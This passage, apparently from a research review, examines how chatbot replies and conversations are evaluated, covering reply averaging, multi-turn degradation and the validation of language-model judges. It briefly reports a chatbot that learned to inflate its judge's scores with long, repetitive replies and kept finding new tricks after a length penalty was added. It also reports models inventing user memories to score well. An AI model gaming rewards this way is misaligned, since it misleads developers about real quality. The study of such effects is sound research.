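The share of appropriate replies predicted the annotators' ratings moderately well but barely predicted the users' ratings. Even the 0.50 may be too high, because annotators who already liked a conversation may have judged its replies more leniently.

Noise in the users' ratings can't fully explain the 0.16, because the users' sentiment predicted the same ratings considerably better. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users forget earlier parts of a spoken conversation, while annotators can reread them but can't hear the user's tone. The label is probably another reason, since an appropriate reply can still bore the user. This study and the earlier one differ in too many ways to attribute the whole drop from 0.85 to the lack of human conversations,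 but this one gives much less support for averaging.

An average also ignores the order of the replies. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, found that later turns had more effect on ratings of the conversation. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, emphasise the beginning, because conversations that made a bad first impression tended to get lower overall ratings. Both findings are reasons not to weight every turn equally, though they suggest giving more weight to different turns.

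Averages also hide serious mistakes. If a chatbot gives nine replies worth a 5 and one cruel reply worth a 1, it averages 4.6, well above a chatbot whose ten replies all get a 4. *Soda-Eval* (2024) therefore argues for using the lowest reply score, since a conversation with a critical error can't be good. But when it applied this rule, most conversations got a 2, so the scores did little to distinguish them. The rule also penalises long conversations. If each reply has a 10% chance of being bad, 41% of conversations with five replies will contain a bad one, compared with 88% of those with twenty.

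### Metrics applied to whole conversations

Yeh and colleagues tested metrics on whole conversations as well as single replies. One dataset they used, FED, contains conversations between people and the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku, and some between two people. It includes ratings of single replies and of 125 whole conversations. Another, DSTC9, has ratings of 2,200 conversations between people and chatbots, averaging 27 utterances each. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings, starting with the mixed pool of DailyDialog replies for comparison.

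| Metric | Replies, mixed pool | Replies, FED | Conversations, FED | Conversations, DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H | 0.688 | 0.201 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| GRADE | 0.600 | 0.134 | −0.034 | −0.078 |
| USR | 0.582 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.019 |
| DEB | 0.516 | 0.230 | −0.130 | 0.085 |
| DynaEval | 0.167 | 0.319 | 0.503 | 0.093 |

The first four metrics look useful in the mixed pool but nearly useless on conversations. Most of that drop appears already on FED's single replies, which have longer contexts and come from better chatbots. GRADE fell from 0.600 in the mixed pool to 0.134 on those replies, and its further fall to −0.034 on conversations is small enough to be due to chance.

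DEB gives clearer evidence against averaging. Its correlation with human ratings in FED fell from 0.230 on replies to −0.130 on conversations, a drop too large to attribute to chance. If people rated a conversation by the average quality of its replies, and DEB's errors were independent, its correlation should be at least as high on conversations as on replies. However, this result only shows that DEB's scores failed to predict the conversation ratings, and human ratings of the same replies might have predicted them better.

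DynaEval did best on FED conversations, probably because it learned to distinguish well-formed conversations from deliberately spoiled ones. *FineD-Eval* (2022) likewise found that metrics designed for conversations were significantly better at scoring them than metrics designed for replies. But DynaEval's correlation was only 0.093 on DSTC9, so a metric designed for conversations may not work on new ones.

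Reply metrics don't generally become reliable when used to compare whole systems on DSTC9. GRADE had a system-level correlation of −0.674, so it tended to give better chatbots lower scores. FlowScore's was 0.907, but its correlation on individual conversations was only 0.147.

### The same request, alone and late in a conversation

Even if averaging worked perfectly, a test with fixed contexts could mislead if replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, tested this by giving models the same request with and without an earlier conversation:

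1. They took requests from AlpacaEval.
2. They generated earlier user messages on related topics, for a total of up to eight user messages per conversation. Each message made sense on its own, so the final request needed no information from the earlier ones.
3. GPT-4 wrote the replies to the earlier messages.
4. The model under test answered the final request at the end of this conversation, and also answered it as a single prompt.
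5. GPT-4.1 judged which of the two replies was better.

If the earlier conversation makes no difference, the late reply should win 50% of the time. The researchers also compared both kinds of reply with GPT-4's answer to the single prompt. These are some of the results:

| Model | Late reply beats own single reply | Late reply beats GPT-4 | Single reply beats GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
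| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 41.1% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 18.7% | 16.3% |

For nine of the ten models tested, late replies lost more often than they won. GPT-5 Chat had the best single replies of the ten, but its late replies won only 40.2% of the time.

The two kinds of comparison don't always agree. GPT-5 Nano and Llama 3.1 8B lost clearly to their own single replies but did no worse against GPT-4 late in a conversation. Reply length may be one reason, because the comparisons with GPT-4 correct for it, while the comparison with a model's own reply only counts wins. A model that has already covered part of a topic may sensibly write less, and a judge that favors long replies would mark it down for this. The losses that appear in both comparisons, such as those of GPT-5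 Chat and Olmo 3.1, are therefore more convincing.

Training can reduce the gap. When Graf and colleagues trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 more conversations, its win rate against its own single replies rose from 30.1% to 41.9%. When they used only the first exchange of each added conversation, the win rate still rose to 40.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from extra chat data of any kind, and at most a small part came from training on long conversations.

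*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 238 series of real questions from patients and scored models' answers at each turn. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question and Claude Haiku 72.3, a difference that could be due to chance. By the third question, GPT-5 had fallen to 59.0 and Claude Haiku to 47.3. Testing only first answers would have missed most of the difference between them. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the scores don't show how much of each model's decline came from the conversation itself. However, both models faced the same kind of questions.

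### When earlier mistakes are part of the context

GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies in the conversations built by Graf and colleagues, so the tested model never had to continue from its own. Most other single-reply tests don't require this either. In real use, a chatbot's mistake stays in the conversation and can affect everything that follows.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two chatbots each give a bad reply 5% of the time after a good one. After a bad reply, chatbot A is again bad 5% of the time, while chatbot B builds on its mistake and is bad 80% of the time. Let *p* be the chance of a bad reply after a good one, *q* the chance after a bad one, and *b* the share of bad replies in a long conversation. A bad reply can follow either kind, so

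*b* = *p*(1 − *b*) + *qb*

and therefore *b* = *p* / (1 − *q* + *p*). For chatbot A, this is 5%. For chatbot B, it is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. In a test whose contexts contain only good replies, both would score 95%, however many replies the researchers collected.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment on long tasks that separates the effect of a model's earlier mistakes from the effect of length. The researchers controlled how many mistakes appeared in the model's earlier answers, then measured its accuracy at a fixed later turn. When the earlier answers were all correct, any decline in accuracy had to come from length. Adding mistakes to the history made further mistakes more likely, so length was not the only cause of the decline.

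Other evidence comes from tasks split over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which 15 models received 600 instructions either all at once or piece by piece. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The researchers attributed the drop to models answering too early and relying too much on their earlier replies.

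In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' scores fell by 0.137 to 0.224 when instructions came in pieces instead of all at once. Grok scored highest with complete instructions, but Luna's score fell the least.

To test how much the models' own earlier replies contributed to the loss, the researchers replaced each of them with the word "Acknowledged" and had each model write its final reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about 15% of the loss. Filler as long as the original replies had almost the same effect, so the gain did not come from shortening the context.

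The average gain was small, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. Some of these would have changed anyway, because repeated runs did not always agree even at a temperature of 0. Removing earlier replies helped when models had to choose the right software functions to call, but hurt when they wrote code, probably because it deleted useful work. These tasks have checkable answers, so the numbers don't apply directly to open-domain chat.

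Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 write new replies to users' messages from real ChatGPT conversations, with the original conversation as context. Another language model checked the new replies for faults carried over from earlier ones. In one case, a user added a new place to a story and GPT-5.2 confused it with an old one. The checker flagged 14.3% of replies, spread over 39.3% of conversations. If faults occurred independently and every conversation had the average of about five replies, around 53% of conversations would contain one. The faults therefore seem to cluster, which could be because one fault makes another more likely or because conversations differ in length and difficulty.

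When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the fault disappeared from all 96 flagged replies they retested. This rules out length as the cause but is otherwise unsurprising, since the fault was no longer there to copy. The earlier replies also came from the original data, not from GPT-5.2. Fixed contexts can therefore show whether a model copies mistakes already in them, but not how often it would make those mistakes itself.

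Huang and colleagues also found evidence supporting single-reply tests. In their data, 36.4% of users' messages could be answered without any earlier context, and the latest exchange was often enough for the rest. A fixed context should matter little for such messages.

### The same chatbots judged both ways

In 2020, Finch and Choi still called it a hypothesis that live conversations give more reliable results than single replies, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already compared the two methods on the same chatbots. Ghandeharioun's team built six neural chatbots and a second version of each, also trained to represent the emotion and meaning of every message. Some crowdworkers compared single replies from the two versions, with ties allowed. Others chatted with one version for at least three turns and rated its quality.

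| Chatbot and training data | Single replies: altered preferred | Single replies: original preferred | Conversation rating: altered | Conversation rating: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRED, films | 40.8% | 24.5% | 2.35 | 2.18 |
| VHRED, films | 36.9% | 36.6% | 2.33 | 2.02 |
| VHCR, films | 33.0% | 29.0% | 2.55 | 2.13 |
| HRED, Reddit | 31.3% | 29.5% | 2.71 | 2.53 |
| VHRED, Reddit | 39.0% | 34.0% | 2.86 | 2.69 |
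| VHCR, Reddit | 33.7% | 27.3% | 2.69 | 2.62 |

Raters of single replies agreed poorly, with median kappas of 0.18 and 0.12, and often chose a tie, while ratings of whole conversations significantly favoured the altered versions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take this as evidence for live evaluation. But the significance test for conversations pooled all 565 ratings and summed scores for five qualities, whereas the table shows single-reply results separately for each pair. Both methods favoured the altered version in all six pairs. Random single-reply results would have had a 1 in 64 chance of matching the conversations that well.

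The sizes of the differences didn't match, but the margins of error are too wide for that to mean much. In one of the study's examples, a chatbot answered "you're weird" with an apology. The reply seems reasonable on its own, but the chatbot had already apologised repeatedly in the same conversation.

Later comparisons don't settle the question either. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) argues that live conversations better reflect what a system can do because their results varied more, but some of that variation may come from the human partners. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) found that none of 20 fixed tests ranked audio models exactly as users did in live conversation. The closest match was a test of guessing a speaker's age. However, an exact match is a strict standard, and many of the tests measured something other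 than conversation.

A study could decide the question by using the same chatbots and the same group of raters throughout, with no human replies among those rated. People would talk to every chatbot and rate the conversations. Other raters would then score two sets of replies from each chatbot without knowing which set was which. One set would come from the chatbot's own conversations, and the other would be its replies to fixed contexts taken from conversations between people.

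If a chatbot's average reply rating predicted its conversation rating when the replies came from its own conversations, but not when they were written for fixed contexts, the fixed contexts would be the problem. If neither average predicted it, the problem would more likely be averaging itself, provided the ratings were reliable enough. To check their reliability, the researchers would need to repeat some ratings and calculate a noise ceiling. They would also need many chatbots, because a system-level correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95 with ten chatbots, and of 0.62 to 0.90 even with thirty.

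Part of the data for this study already exists in Finch and colleagues' 400 conversations with four chatbots, which have ratings for every reply and every conversation. Also collecting the same chatbots' replies to fixed contexts would make a useful pilot, although four systems are too few for a firm answer.

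## Whether language-model judges solve the problem

A large language model (LLM) judge needs no training on rated replies. A developer writes down what makes a reply good, adds the context and the candidate reply, and asks the model for a score. This avoids ADEM's problem of training on a few thousand ratings shaped by one group of crowdworkers. But the developer still has to show that the scores measure how good the replies are, usually by correlating them with human ratings.

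### How a judge scores a reply

A typical prompt contains the context, the candidate reply, the criteria, and the scale or answer format. The judge can score one reply, choose the better of two, or go through a checklist. In the cooking example, it might rate the relevance of "That sounds nice" from 1 to 5, compare it with "Does she eat meat?", or check whether the reply helps the user decide what to cook. Some prompts also include examples. Lu and colleagues included six when they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate their role-play replies.

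In *LLM-EVAL*, an early example of a language-model judge, Lin and Chen (2023) prompted Claude v1.3 to score content, grammar, relevance and appropriateness all at once, either from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 100. On six datasets, the scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.47 with overall human ratings, compared with 0.31 for each of the trained metrics USR, USL-H and GRADE. The choice of scale hardly mattered. Adding a human reference reply didn't help on average, and on ConvAI2 it lowered the correlation from 0.59 to 0.43.

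The improvement probably came from the range of faults that a large language model can recognise, including on-topic but bad replies, which USR and USL-H had rarely seen in training. The judge did better than USL-H everywhere, but by very different amounts:

| Human ratings of | USL-H | LLM-Eval, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, mixed DailyDialog pool | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Replies, GRADE's DailyDialog pool | 0.11 | 0.32 |
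| Replies, FED | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Conversations, FED | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Conversations, DSTC9 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The correlation also depended heavily on which replies the judge scored. It was 0.71 on one set of replies to DailyDialog conversations but 0.32 on another, where the trained metric DEB did slightly better, at 0.34.

### Recent results in favour of judges

Language-model judges have since become much better. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue over several turns, compared language models with people who graded replies against written rubrics. Over 1,712 grades, o4 Mini's kappa with the human graders was 0.873, and the weakest of the six judges reached 0.765. Few pairs of human raters in this field agree that well on overall quality. Rubrics help because they specify what both people and models should look for.

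*MultiTalk* (2026) tested judges on conversations with several speakers. Gemma-4-31B's scores had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 with human scores on three groups of measures, while Qwen3.5-27B's had correlations of 0.73 to 0.77. The 100 samples came from five speech models, so differences between those five models may account for part of both judges' correlations.

*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) reports that for ordinary chat, human and LLM ratings aligned closely, while word-overlap scores diverged from both. One example shows why overlap fails. If the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", a reply that replaces "Yes" with "No" still gets a BLEU score of 89 out of 100.

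Their test of the judges was easier than comparing two current chatbots. It used 20 dialogues, each with the original human reply and replies from two systems built on T5, an older language model. A judge could match the raters fairly well by recognising the human replies. Also, only two people rated the replies, and one of them was Traum. The study supports using a judge instead of BLEU, but it can't show how well the judge would separate two good replies.

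### When nearly every reply gets top marks

Even an accurate judge is hard to validate when the replies are good. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emotional-support chatbots could use what a person had told them in earlier sessions. GPT-4o played the user and then rated each dialogue from 1 to 5. To check these ratings, people rated 30 examples from each of two versions of Mistral-24B. One version read the user's full history, and the other retrieved the most relevant sessions.

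The judge's ratings of the full-history version had a weighted kappa of 0.57 with the human ratings and matched them exactly 70% of the time. For the retrieval version, exact agreement rose to 86.7%, but kappa fell to 0.19. Chen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a ceiling effect, meaning the human ratings were crowded at the top of the scale.

In an invented example with the same two rates of agreement, a human and a judge each mark 30 replies, using only 4s and 5s.

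| | Mixed marks | Nearly all 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Both give 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Human gives 5, judge gives 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Human gives 4, judge gives 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 86.7% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.26 |

In the last column, two raters who each give 5s at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of replies, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Changing the marks for a single reply can also change kappa a lot, as with the yes-or-no question in ADEM's trials.

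Exact agreement doesn't show that the judge captures meaningful distinctions, although Chen and colleagues argue that it does and that it better reflects how well the judge did. In the example, the human gave 27 of the 30 replies a 5, so a program that always printed 5 would match the human 90% of the time, more often than the judge, without making any distinctions. A low kappa doesn't prove that the judge is bad either, because there was almost nothing for it to distinguish.

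The scores the judge gave were also near the top of the scale. GPT-4o gave the retrieval version of Mistral-24B an average of 4.90 each for memory, personalisation and emotional support. It gave its own dialogues 5.00 on all three, with either form of history. Nobody could use this test to show that a later model was better than GPT-4o. Harder conversations would make improvements easier to detect, as would asking which of two dialogues is better, since one can be better even if both deserve a 5.

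Scores were lower when the models had no access to the user's history, with GPT-3.5-turbo getting 2.95 for memory and GPT-4o getting 1.84. Chen and colleagues say that some models scored relatively well by inventing plausible experiences for the user. If so, the judge gave credit for memories that the chatbot couldn't have had.

### When the human raters disagree

Language-model judges are even harder to validate when human raters disagree. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) studied practice consultations between medical students and simulated patients. Two people and GPT-4o-mini rated each of 12 dialogues.

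| | Agreement between people (intraclass correlation) | Judge and people, Pearson | Judge and people, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

True reliability can't be negative, but an estimate of it falls below zero when two people's marks for the same dialogue differ more than marks for different dialogues do. If the true reliability for coherence were zero, the noise ceiling would also be zero, and a correlation of 0.76 could only be due to chance.

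With 12 dialogues, luck is a serious possibility. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.76 runs from about 0.33 to 0.93, and the much lower Spearman correlation suggests that one or two extreme dialogues account for much of the result. The agreement between human raters is just as uncertain. For the ceiling to reach 0.76, one person's ratings would need a reliability of about 0.41, and 12 dialogues are too few to rule that out. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini judges coherence well. Its apparent failure on naturalness is also inconclusive, because the interval there runs from −0.52 to 0.63.

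The judge did better on the examination checklist, which covers points such as whether the student asked about allergies. On 67 recorded dialogues, its scores had an intraclass correlation with the human evaluators' scores of 0.41 overall and 0.85 for consultations that involved only a patient and no documents.

The type of question also mattered in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.35 for intentionality and style, but above 0.5 for how close a reply was in meaning to the real human reply and how much of that reply's information it included. For the last two criteria, the judge had a text to compare against. With 50 samples, the interval for intentionality runs from 0.07 to 0.56, and without a reliability figure for the human ratings we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the judge. Newer models may also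 do better.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, provide the missing figure for another judge, GPT-4o. Three trained raters scored 70 emotionally or ethically difficult dialogues, using the same instructions as the judge. Dividing the judge's rank correlations by the noise ceiling gives these rough estimates:

| | Reliability of average human rating | Judge's correlation | Corrected for noise |
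|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

In Deng and colleagues' data, people agreed with each other about as well on ethical guidance as on tone, but the judge, GPT-4o, did much worse on ethical guidance. Random disagreement between raters explains little of that gap, so GPT-4o must have applied the criterion differently from the people. Deng and colleagues advise caution about ethical judgments because people agree less on them, but their own data don't support that reason.

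A judge can also agree well with people on broad qualities. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) had people rate 360 dialogues, covering 12 systems, in which a simulated user asked a coding agent for help. The ratings used a three-point scale with a description of each point. As a judge, Gemma 4 31B had a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the human ratings for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Among pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly, it matched the human order in all 42 pairs for naturalness and in 43 of 51 for coherence.

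The systems differed widely, which made the task easier. Those built on Devstral 2 Small never answered the user in 23% to 34% of dialogues, a fault that any judge should notice. Of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve systems, the ranking test left out 24 for naturalness and 15 for coherence because people had found no clear difference. Leaving them out makes sense because there is no reliable human order to match, but two versions of a good chatbot would often form such a pair. Even among the clear pairs, the coherence judge got about one in six wrong.

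### Agreeing with itself

Developers sometimes test a judge by running it again on the same replies. Tiwari had the two small judges score each of GPT-2's 300 answers three times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overrating, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

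LLaMA was the more consistent of the two judges but the less accurate, overrating the answers by 23 points on average. Repeating a score couldn't reveal this because repetition measures only the random part of a judge's error.

The nine human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so noisy human ratings can't explain the judges' low correlations with people. That agreement is far higher than in most studies of chat replies, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly wrong. The judges also did much better on some tasks than others. Qwen's correlation with people was 0.68 on factual questions but only 0.13 on writing tasks, which are closer to open-domain chat.

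Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. The two models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either did with the human scores, so the models probably shared some errors. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures consistency and correlation with people separately, which at least keeps a developer from mistaking one for the other.

### Long replies and familiar style

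Judges may reward length, but a high score for a long reply doesn't prove it, because the reply may be better. Deng and colleagues suspect that long replies inflated engagement scores. Llama-2-7b-chat wrote repetitive replies averaging 170 tokens and scored 7.5 out of 10, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 70 tokens and scored 7.2. But length doesn't predict the score across these models. GPT-4o scored highest, at 8.2, with an average of only 64 tokens, and Emotional-LLaMA scored 6.8 with 112.

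Tiwari tested for a length effect among individual answers by calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how closely judge and human scores would agree if all answers were equally long:

*r*′ = (*r*ⱼₕ − *r*ⱼₗ*r*ₕₗ) / √[(1 − *r*ⱼₗ²)(1 − *r*ₕₗ²)]

Here *r*ⱼₕ is the correlation between judge and human scores, and *r*ⱼₗ and *r*ₕₗ are their respective correlations with length. For LLaMA, these are 0.275, 0.091 and 0.159, so the corrected correlation is 0.265. For Qwen, the correction raised the correlation from 0.340 to 0.364. Length made little difference here, but no answer was longer than 365 characters, and current chatbots often write far more.

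The danger is greater when a developer uses a judge's scores to train or select a chatbot. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* used Qwen2.5-3B as both the chatbot and its judge. The judge's scores rose steadily during training, while the replies became long and repetitive, with needless questions and reassurances. Before training, human annotators preferred the chatbot's reply to the real human one 36.5% of the time. After training, they never did. The researchers tried adding a reward based on length, but the chatbot then learned other ways to inflate its score. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge helps, though the researchers didn't train a chatbot against it. Deriu and colleagues had found the same weakness in trained metrics.

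A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In the study by Bonzi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini rated how much each dialogue resembled a real spoken conversation. Recordings of students acting out consultations averaged 3.2 out of 5, while dialogues written entirely by GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.6, the highest score of any model. Dialogues by Gemini and Claude models also scored higher than the recordings. Transcription errors and awkward acting may have lowered the recordings' scores, but the researchers also suspect that the judge favoured the tidy style of language models over hesitant speech.

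They note that GPT-4o-mini didn't come first on every measure, which is true, but it did come first on naturalness and coherence. To tell self-preference from quality, we need human ratings of the same dialogues. If *J* is the judge's average score and *H* the human average, then

self-preference = (*J* − *H*) for its own replies − (*J* − *H*) for other models' replies

Suppose a judge scores its own replies 4.5 and another model's 4.2, while people score them 4.0 and 3.9. The judge overrates its own replies by 0.5 and the other model's by 0.3, so its self-preference is 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is general leniency, which doesn't affect the ranking.

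Deng and colleagues checked GPT-4o for self-preference by having both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 rate the same dialogues, and found no strong effect. GPT-4o led the second-best chatbot by 0.52 points out of 10 when it judged itself and by 0.46 when Gemini was the judge. A second judge from another company is a useful check on self-preference, but it can't detect a preference that both judges share.

*Audio MultiChallenge* guards against self-preference by excluding the models it tests from judging. This may not be enough, because OpenAI made both the main judge, o4 Mini, and one of the tested models, GPT-4o Audio Preview.

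### The judge's own sampling settings

Raising a judge's temperature makes its individual scores less stable, but the average of several scores can still rank replies about as accurately. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, a judge scored 30 replies five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the average of the five scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the replies' true level of sycophancy at all three temperatures.

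This is partly because averaging five scores reduces a standard deviation of 1.01 to about 0.45. The replies also came from only three widely separated levels, so moderate noise would rarely put them in the wrong order. Temperature matters more for a developer who filters replies by a single score than for one who averages hundreds of scores per chatbot.

In comparisons, difficulty seems to affect a judge's consistency more than temperature does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable Qwen3-4B's choices were as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. On easier material, the instability score stayed between 0.12 and 0.13. On harder material, it was 0.38 at every temperature, so a low temperature would not have made the judge dependable on close comparisons.

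*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, likewise found that changing Qwen3-32B's temperature between 0.3 and 1 moved its alignment score by at most 0.6 percentage points. Letting another judge, QwQ-32B, reason before answering changed its score by at most 0.3 points. Rewriting the prompt had a much larger effect. When given a correct answer to refer to, Qwen3-32B scored 4.8 to 6.5 points higher with a separate rubric for each measure than with a free-form prompt.
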